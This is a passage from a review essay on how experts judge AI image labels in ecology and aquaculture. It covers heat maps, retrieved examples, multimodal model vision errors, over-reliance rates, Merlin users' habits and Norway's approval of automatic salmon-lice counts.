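In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 healthcare practitioners examine chest X-rays with advice from an AI system. Written explanations led the practitioners to rely too much on the advice, but combining the text with heat maps reduced this overreliance.

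A similar experiment with ecologists would need to include plenty of wrong labels and report how many of them people accept, because overall accuracy can improve even when people accept more wrong labels. Suppose experts review 80 right labels and 20 wrong ones. Without transcripts, they accept 64 right labels and 8 wrong ones, so 76 of their 100 decisions are correct. With transcripts, they accept 76 right labels and 12 wrong ones, so 84 decisions are correct, but they accept 50% more wrong labels. That increase might be acceptable for estimating a regional total but not for issuing fines.

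Asking follow-up questions in the web application has the same limits, because GPT-4o's reply is new text written after it chose the label. A question may help if the expert can check the answer, such as where the access road is. An answer to "Why did you call this a pond?" needs the same testing as the original transcript.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the label. The simplest method covers one patch at a time with a grey square and records how much the model's score falls. If covering a feed shed lowers the score for "pond" from 0.9 to 0.5, the shed gets a strong colour. This tests the model directly, but a grey square is unusual in a satellite image and may itself affect the score.

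Grad-CAM, another common method, works on the features inside a neural network, such as edges or textures. At each location it calculates

heat = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ)

where Aₖ is how strongly feature k appears there, and wₖ is how much that feature raises or lowers the label's score, averaged over the image. If straight edges have a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.5, and tree canopy has a strength of 3 and a weight of −0.2, the heat is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.

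A saliency map can look sensible but give the user little information about the model. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. A faithful map should then change completely, since the network can no longer classify anything. Grad-CAM's maps did change, but those from some other methods stayed much the same and mostly traced the edges in the image. An ecologist who saw a pond outlined in such a map could easily conclude that the model had recognised the pond.

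Passing this test doesn't make a map useful for catching errors, because a map shows where the evidence was but not how the model interpreted it. A salt pan may light up exactly as a pond would. Attention maps, such as those made for the pond classifiers, have a similar problem. The models tested by Lyu and colleagues still attended to an object when they accepted a false statement about it.

The largest early user study of these displays is *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022), with nearly 1,000 participants. It covered Grad-CAM and three other methods, two of which compare parts of an image with typical parts learned from the training images. The explanations led people to trust predictions, including wrong ones, and didn't help them reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The participants weren't ecologists, and an expert might get more out of the same displays, but a project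 would need to test that before relying on it.

Heat maps are more useful for finding a fault that recurs across many images. If the maps for a hundred "pond" labels all highlight the surrounding pasture, the developers can blank out the pasture and retest the model, much as Greenstreet and colleagues did when they masked the land around ponds.

### Similar examples

AiSciVision's retrieved examples are easier to check than its written reasons, because they are real images with known labels. An expert can see whether they resemble the new image and may notice if one has the wrong label. The system measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers:

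similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24 / 25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction.

Two images can be similar in ways unrelated to the target. CLIP learned from general images, so it may match two leaf scans because of their lighting or position and miss a small lesion. The three most similar labelled images gave the right label for only 80 of the 100 pond images and 78 of the eelgrass images, but for 95 of the solar panel images, so similar examples are much better evidence for solar panels.

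AiSciVision always shows one example with the target and one without, so the expert can't see how the other similar images are labelled. If nine of the ten closest images show natural lakes and one shows a fish pond, the expert still sees one of each. Showing all ten with their similarity scores would be more informative.

The test results show only the average effect of giving GPT-4o examples, not whether it used them for a particular image. With all the labels available, adding examples raised the number of correct eelgrass labels from 74 to 86 but left the pond result at 85. To find out whether an example affected a particular label, a user could replace that example with the next most similar one and run the image again.

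Other teams have continued with this design. *DeepTaxon* (2026) applies retrieval to identifying species, and *Retrieval-Guided Photovoltaic Inventory Estimation from Satellite Imagery for Distribution Grid Planning* (2026) applies it to solar panels. *Solar Photovoltaic Assessment with Large Language Model* (2025) and its follow-up, *Cross-Domain Generalization of Multimodal LLMs for Global Photovoltaic Assessment* (2025), instead prompt and fine-tune GPT-4o. Both ask the model for structured answers, such as the number and location of panels, which an expert can check against the image more quickly than a page of reasoning.

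### How well current models read images

GPT-4o is now an old model, and its results depend heavily on the type of image. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2026) found that general models mostly did better than models built for satellite images at two tasks, including classifying land cover in Sentinel-2 images. GPT-4o was the best of the closed models tested.

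GPT-4o did much worse on multispectral images, which include bands such as near-infrared that ordinary photographs lack. *Earth-OneVision* (2026) compares it with a specialist model of only two billion parameters. GPT-4o identified types of urban and natural land with 16% accuracy, against 59% for the specialist, and tree species with 17%, against 56%. The specialist's developers ran the comparison, but the gaps are large.

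*Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested models small enough to run on hardware already used with wildlife cameras. When asked an open question, the models could confidently give species names that don't exist. A project can catch invented names by checking every answer against a list of local species, but this won't catch a real name given to the wrong animal.

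The leading models of late 2026 are far better than GPT-4o at most tasks, but they still sometimes misread images. On *MarrBench* (2026), a set of classic vision tasks, Gemini 4 Argon scored 65 out of 100, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60. One task, outlining glands in a medical image, resembles outlining lesions on a leaf. All three models traced all 11 glands, but their scores on this task ranged from 40 to 65.

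Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar questions. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the team calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries | Right on all 16 tries, vision questions |
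| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |

About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Many were near misses, such as a count off by one. More reasoning helped much less with images than with mathematics. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its score for 16 correct answers rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 67% to 70% on vision. A longer transcript is therefore weak evidence that a model has read the image correctly. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes examples of leading models that described detailed, coordinate-based counts of rings and still got the total wrong.

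Inspecting an image in several rounds, as AiSciVision does, helps with some of these errors. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), running models in an agent loop on 387 tasks reduced misidentified objects and people from 181 to 147, and misread orientations from 117 to 93. But errors in which a model mistakenly judged two overlapping things to be lined up in depth hardly changed, going from 102 to 101.

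These failure rates can't be assumed to hold for ponds or eelgrass, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, used everyday images and allowed no tools. But the pattern of errors matters for checking labels. If a model were right on 97% of tries and its errors were independent, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The top five models averaged 86%, because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. Asking again would not expose these mistakes, but it would reveal the other half, where the answers varied.

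A second model may not expose these errors either. In one group of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions caused few errors. If several models agree that a salt pan is a fish pond, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, even when each gives a well-written explanation.

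## How expert users decide when to rely on a label

An expert has to accept or reject the label whether the system shows a score, a heat map or written reasoning. Researchers often study this decision by asking people how much they trust the system, but two people who give the same answer can differ widely in which labels they accept.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting wrong labels, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. Each has its own rate:

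over-reliance = wrong labels accepted / all wrong labels shown

under-reliance = right labels rejected / all right labels shown

Suppose two experts review the same 200 tiles that a model has labelled "pond". The label is right for 160 tiles and wrong for 40. On a questionnaire, both experts rate their trust in the model at 5 out of 7.

| | Right labels rejected | Under-reliance | Wrong labels accepted | Over-reliance |
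| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A | 8 of 160 | 5% | 28 of 40 | 70% |
| Expert B | 48 of 160 | 30% | 4 of 40 | 10% |

Expert A makes more correct decisions than expert B (164 against 148), but barely more than someone who accepted every label (160). Expert B is much better at catching wrong labels. If an agency fined the owner of every accepted pond, expert A's review would lead to 28 wrongful fines and expert B's to four. Expert A's review would be better for counting ponds, because its total of 180 is 20 too high, while expert B's total of 116 is 44 too low.

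Both rates depend on which labels a person accepts, but the questionnaire is about the system as a whole, so it measures neither. Even with a record of every click, calculating the rates requires knowing which labels were correct.

The sceptics in Beck and colleagues' experiment showed that attitudes are somewhat connected to behaviour. But project staff can't tell from a reviewer's scepticism how many wrong labels that reviewer accepts.

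Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Humans, AI, and Context* that a rating doesn't measure trust if participants have nothing to lose, because trusting something means being exposed to its mistakes.

### How bird-watchers use an identification app

Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, a free phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Seven of them knew little about birds, six knew a moderate amount and seven knew a lot.

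Most participants were impressed with the app and thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten. They also trusted it because its developer, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, has a long record in bird research. One participant reasoned that an app with so many users must be accurate.

But they did not accept every identification. Several considered how likely the species was to be in the area, and one said of the app's suggestions, "if it's a super rare bird, then definitely not." They were also more sceptical when the bird was hard to identify, as with the many small brown species that even ornithologists confuse. Some compared their photograph or recording with the app's reference examples, tried to see a bird they had only heard, or asked more experienced birders. Four of the 20 disregarded identifications they couldn't confirm.

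Most of these checks require knowledge of birds, such as which species are rare locally and which look alike. A beginner can compare two photographs, but an experienced birder knows to check the shape of the bill. Three participants who knew little about birds said they couldn't judge the app's accuracy. One thought it had been perfect so far, but added, "I don't know enough to know if it would be making mistakes." Users may therefore trust the app highly because they have seen it be right over a long period, or because they haven't noticed its mistakes.

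None of the participants described a real situation in which they had decided against using the Merlin app, but some said they would in imagined situations with more at stake. In one, a vet needed to know the species of a sick bird to treat it. Some participants would have recommended Merlin, one with a "triple check" of the answer. Others would not have, mainly because they expected the app to fail. They pointed out that a bird the vet can't identify is probably a difficult one, that sick birds are often young, and that the developers had probably not trained the app on sick birds.

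The sick bird case was therefore harder as well as more serious, so these answers don't show that high stakes alone would deter people. In the other imagined situation, a game show with money to win or lose, the choice depended largely on how much time people had and whether the clue was a picture or a sound.

These interviews are good evidence of how active users say they decide. Kim and colleagues didn't check whether the bird identifications users accepted were correct, so the study doesn't show how well those users decide. It also leaves out people who had tried the app and given up on it.

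### Why scientists leave AI software unused

Users can decide whether to rely on a label only once they have a working system. Simkute, Luger and colleagues (2024), in *It is there, and you need it*, studied a large natural science research centre where scientists had more data than they could process by hand but made little use of AI software developed by colleagues in the same building. They interviewed five people from the development side and five scientists, all at some stage of a PhD.

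The scientists' main problems came before they could judge the software's accuracy. Everyone who demonstrated the software struggled with the command line, where users type commands instead of clicking. One called installation "absolute hell". Instructions were missing, out of date or written for programmers. One scientist thought a day or two of help would have simplified the rest of the project, but was embarrassed to ask about something so basic.

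The developers had expected scientists to manage on their own or ask for help. One developer admitted, "you assume a certain background, but you are probably often not right." The developers also presented the software in technical terms, while the scientists wanted to know whether it would work on their own data. One scientist didn't want to spend time learning a program that might not be good enough. Scientists became much more interested when developers ran the software on data they were already working with.

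Two of the scientists had worked closely with the developers and were more positive about the software than the others. In one joint project, the two sides needed about three months of weekly meetings before they could understand each other. Regular contact may well have made the scientists more positive, but people who were already keen on the software may also have been more likely to join such projects.

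The scientists weren't rejecting correct labels, so this was not under-reliance. A more accurate model or better explanations of its labels would not have helped someone who couldn't install it. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, and the scientists were not seagrass, aquaculture or solar specialists.

### What projects have measured and what developers assert

Indigenous rangers in West Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, use wildlife cameras to learn how land management affects animals that matter to them. They recently began using MegaDetector, a model that finds images that contain animals. Eco News' *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (2026) reports that this cut the number of images to analyse from 925,088 to 172,290 and the processing time from six months to two. The time people spent on data processing fell less, from 52.6 to 41.8 hours a fortnight,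 and rangers gave more attention to identifying species.

These figures measure work saved but not whether the decisions were correct. The rangers still verify the remaining images, but if nobody looks at the 752,798 that MegaDetector removed, the project relies entirely on the model for those. If only 0.5% of them showed an animal, the project would miss about 3,800 animal images. Checking a random sample of the removed images would reveal this.

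The rangers keep verifying images for reasons other than distrust of MegaDetector. Cara Penton, an ecologist with the project, says data are "strong" when people have taken part in collecting, verifying and processing them. The work also provides jobs and a way to teach younger rangers. A project can have good reasons for human review that are unrelated to the model's error rate.

Some developers believe distrust is holding back the use of AI for camera images. Cowans (2026) presents wildtag.ai, a free desktop program that classifies images and helps teams check the labels. In the abstract, Cowans describes apprehension about unfamiliar technology as a barrier in itself and asserts that a program that works offline, keeps experts involved and produces shareable results would build the trust needed for adoption. The abstract includes no measurement of apprehension or trust. The program could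 still spread because it requires no coding, which would remove one of the obstacles that Simkute and colleagues found.

In Scotland, regulators use seabed video to check whether sensitive habitats lie near proposed fish farms. *Improving seabed monitoring through standardised imaging and AI analysis* (Halpin, Wilding and colleagues) describes SEA-AI, a project that trained models to recognise several of these habitats. The model for maerl, a hard, coral-like seaweed, was about 95% accurate on survey regions that the team had kept out of training. The models for other species were less reliable, and the horse mussel model was the least reliable because closed mussels look like dark cobbles.

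The project's partners, including two salmon companies and two public agencies, have begun using the maerl model in their own assessments. This is sensible because it had the best test result of the project's models. But accuracy doesn't show how many maerl beds the model misses, and a missed bed could allow a farm to expand over a protected habitat. The case study calls human oversight "essential" but gives no figures on how often people correct the model. The partners also helped develop the tool, so their use of it is weaker evidence than adoption by an outside agency would be.

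*Towards Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Marine Research, Fisheries and Environmental Management* (2026), a guide led by the Spanish research centre AZTI, recommends making AI lawful and accessible to the whole marine sector, managing data responsibly, and validating models under real conditions. According to ECO Magazine's *International Study Presents a Practical Guide*, the guide also argues that involving fishers and other users in the design increases acceptance.

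The guide makes recommendations but does not test whether people who follow them make better decisions. Involving users may make a system more popular without making its labels more accurate. The advice on validation is more useful for deciding what to accept. One example is comparing an automatic analysis of a ship's catch with a manual sample taken in port.

### How Norway came to accept automatic lice counts

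Norwegian fish farming shows how an institution can come to rely on automatic labels in stages. Salmon lice are parasites that spread from farmed salmon to wild fish. Farmers must count them every week, usually on 20 fish per cage, and keep adult females below 0.5 per fish, or 0.2 for six weeks in spring. The counts also influence how much salmon each region may produce. Underwater cameras can photograph many more fish than people can catch, and a model finds the lice and labels them by type.

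A farmer needs a dispensation from Mattilsynet, the Norwegian Food Safety Authority, to report these automatic counts instead of manual ones. Before any farmer had applied, Else Marie Stenevik Djupevåg of Mattilsynet said that farmers would have to test a new method over time while continuing to count by hand. They could correct the automatic counts only for a constant, documented difference from the manual ones. Mattilsynet's guidance for applicants, *Veiledning om kravene til søknader om å bruke nye metoder*, also requires farmers to evaluate the method at their own site.

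Kvarøy Fiskeoppdrett and Seløy Sjøfarm received the first dispensations in 2020, according to Undercurrent News' *Two Norwegian salmon farmers first to get permission to operate* (2020). Both used cameras from Aquabyte. The company's founder says in Fish Farming Expert's *Third salmon farmer gets OK for automatic lice counting* that the first approval took several years and hundreds of pages of documentation. The third dispensation was for a submersible cage in which counting by hand is impractical.

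Comparing cameras with manual counts is unreliable if the manual counts are wrong. Bui, Folkedal and colleagues point out in *Standardisation of manual louse counts for validation of automatic camera systems* that all the dispensations granted before their project were based on agreement with manual counts. People miss lice, and some lice fall off when fish are netted. A camera system adjusted to match such counts would report too few lice.

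Bui and colleagues compared a camera system from OptoScale with two kinds of manual lice count. One was the farm staff's usual weekly count. For the other, trained technicians placed each anaesthetised fish in shallow seawater, searched it with a headlamp and tweezers, and also counted any lice that had fallen off in the anaesthetic tank. The trials covered four small cages and four commercial ones.

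| Type of louse | Correlation of camera with careful counts | Correlation of camera with farm staff's counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult female salmon lice | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Mobile salmon lice | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| *Caligus elongatus*, a different species | 0.70 | 0.18 |

For adult females, the camera's counts agreed with the careful counts about as well as two careful counts of 30 fish from the same cage agreed with each other (0.82 to 0.99). The weaker agreement with the farm staff's counts is probably partly due to chance, because the staff counted only 10 to 20 fish.

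Correlation ignores scale, but Bui and colleagues also give the straight lines that best fit the adult female counts:

camera = 0.132 + 0.737 × careful count

camera = 0.123 + 1.377 × farm staff's count

If a careful count gave 0.2 lice per fish, the camera would report about 0.28 on average, and if farm staff counted 0.2, it would report about 0.40, twice the spring limit. These estimates are rough at such low levels, because the data included cages with up to seven adult female lice per fish. But they help explain why, as Bui and colleagues report, some farmers fear that a camera will force them to treat their fish earlier. The camera may well be more accurate, since it records fish before anyone has netted them.

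Testing the cameras close to the legal limit would be better, but it is difficult. The Institute of Marine Research prefers comparison counts to be done when there are more than about 0.2 adult female lice per fish. At that level, 30 fish carry only about six adult female lice, so chance has a large effect on the count.

The trials also showed that a test has to cover different seasons. OptoScale had one algorithm for clear water and one for murky water. When visibility was below six metres at the small cages, the clear-water algorithm found only about one mobile louse in five. At the commercial farm, the same algorithm matched the careful counts in winter but found too few lice during the spring algal bloom, when the limit is strictest. A farmer who tested it only in winter could have approved it. The murky-water algorithm worked in both seasons.

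These results are strong evidence for one system at two sites, in a study that OptoScale co-authored. They don't apply to every camera on the market. According to *Status automatisk lusetelling* (Djupevåg and Rokkones, 2025), Mattilsynet still held that no automatic method had general approval. In 2024, it gave about 30 businesses dispensations covering seven systems, and in its experience some of the systems in use did not count well enough.

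Mattilsynet has nevertheless kept granting dispensations, partly to learn how the systems perform. Since January 2025, suppliers have had to agree to join government research (SalmonBusiness, *Dispensation for automatic lice counters now tied to participation in govt research*). Under the 2024 conditions, systems must show the lice level before and after calibration, and supervised manual counts can override the supplier's figure. In the longer term, Mattilsynet wants accredited bodies to certify the equipment and keep checking it.

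Manual counts, the alternative to automatic counts, are imperfect too. Lise Charlotte Rokkones of Mattilsynet has called them a fragile basis for regulation, partly because farmers have an incentive to count strategically. Automatic counting doesn't remove that incentive if farmers can choose which result to report. Suppose a cage has 0.20 lice per fish, and independent daily estimates vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of seven estimates will average about 0.13. For this reason, Mattilsynet (2026) recommends collecting every day's figure directly in its report on a trial reporting system.

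According to the same report, the authority can rely on the counts only if nobody alters them after the algorithm produces them, they represent the whole farm, and different systems give comparable results. Farmers worry that early adopters could look worse than neighbours who still count by hand, because automatic counts are usually higher. Farmers also refused to let the trial's participants share data that identified their sites, so the participants had to replay old data with the names hidden.

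### Which cues track correctness

Experts usually can't look up the right answer, so they use cues such as those the Merlin users described. A cue helps only if it differs between right and wrong labels. A developer's reputation may be a reason to try a system, but it doesn't help an expert decide which of the system's labels to rely on, because it is the same for all of them.

Plausibility is a good cue when the expert knows how common the target is, because precision falls as the target becomes rarer. Knowing the location would also have helped the experts in Gooliaff and Hodges's study identify the cats from northern British Columbia, where bobcats probably don't live.

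An expert who rejects every surprising label will miss a species that has just arrived. Checking whether a species fits the place and season also adds less if the model has already used that information. Merlin lets users enter the location and season, so a user who then trusts a label less because the bird is out of season may be counting the same evidence twice.

How difficult an image is for people only partly predicts whether a model will label it correctly. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, people working alone did worse on the photographs that the model had mislabelled. The model's mistakes on horse mussels in the Scottish videos are also easy to understand. However, Kelly and colleagues found many questions that are easy for people but that leading models get wrong, and the oyster detector ODYSSEE became less accurate as images got clearer. Experts can reasonably be wary of labels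 on hard images, but they shouldn't assume that labels on easy ones are correct.

A model's record at the same site is one of the best-supported cues for deciding whether to rely on a label, provided that someone has checked the model's labels there and conditions haven't changed. The pond classifiers' scores in Rondônia were poor predictors of their performance in Amazonas, and the lice counter's record in winter was a poor predictor of its performance in spring. Informal experience is less reliable than a test because users can miss mistakes. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and a user notices half of the mistakes, it will seem to be right 90% of the time.

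Checking a label can show an expert whether it is right, but a label isn't more likely to be right just because it can be checked. The check should use different evidence from the model's. If an app identifies a bird by sound, seeing the bird is a better check than comparing the recording with the app's example of the suggested species, because the suggestion may already have influenced the listener. Discarding every record that can't be confirmed keeps false records out, but it can bias the results in the same way as discarding low-scoring photographs.

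The cost of a mistake has no bearing on whether a label is right. It determines how sure the expert needs to be. If accepting a wrong label costs A and rejecting a right one costs R, accepting is the better choice when

probability that the label is right > A / (A + R)

If a wrongful fine costs an agency €500 and a missed violation costs it €50, the agency should fine someone based on a label only if the label is at least 91% likely to be right. If the two mistakes cost the same, 50% is enough. An expert can use the model's confidence score as that probability only if the score is calibrated on similar images.

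### Missing evidence on specialists

Hardly any research measures how much specialists in seagrass, aquaculture or solar panels rely on AI labels. The studies of EeLISA, the pond classifiers and the solar inventories measure how often the models are wrong, not how often experts accept the wrong labels. The lice trials compared counts, not farmers' decisions. Aquabyte's founder says some farmers cancelled or postponed planned lice treatments after seeing the automatic counts. This is evidence of reliance, but it comes from a supplier and doesn't show whether the farmers were right to wait.

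The closest experiments do not directly study how experts decide when to rely on a label. Radeta and colleagues compared experts and non-experts who marked marine animals in video, and Bondi and colleagues tested only two experts on wildlife photographs. Interviews with Merlin users describe people's reasoning in the most detail, but most of the participants were hobbyists.

A direct study of over-reliance would have to show specialists many wrong labels. If an expert accepts 12 of 30 wrong labels, the over-reliance rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of 25 to 58%. Having ten experts review the same 30 mistakes would show how much they differ, but the result might not apply to other kinds of mistake. The reference labels should come from evidence that participants can't see, such as a visit to a pond, an inspection of a roof or a DNA test on a lesion, so that shared mistakes don't count as correct.
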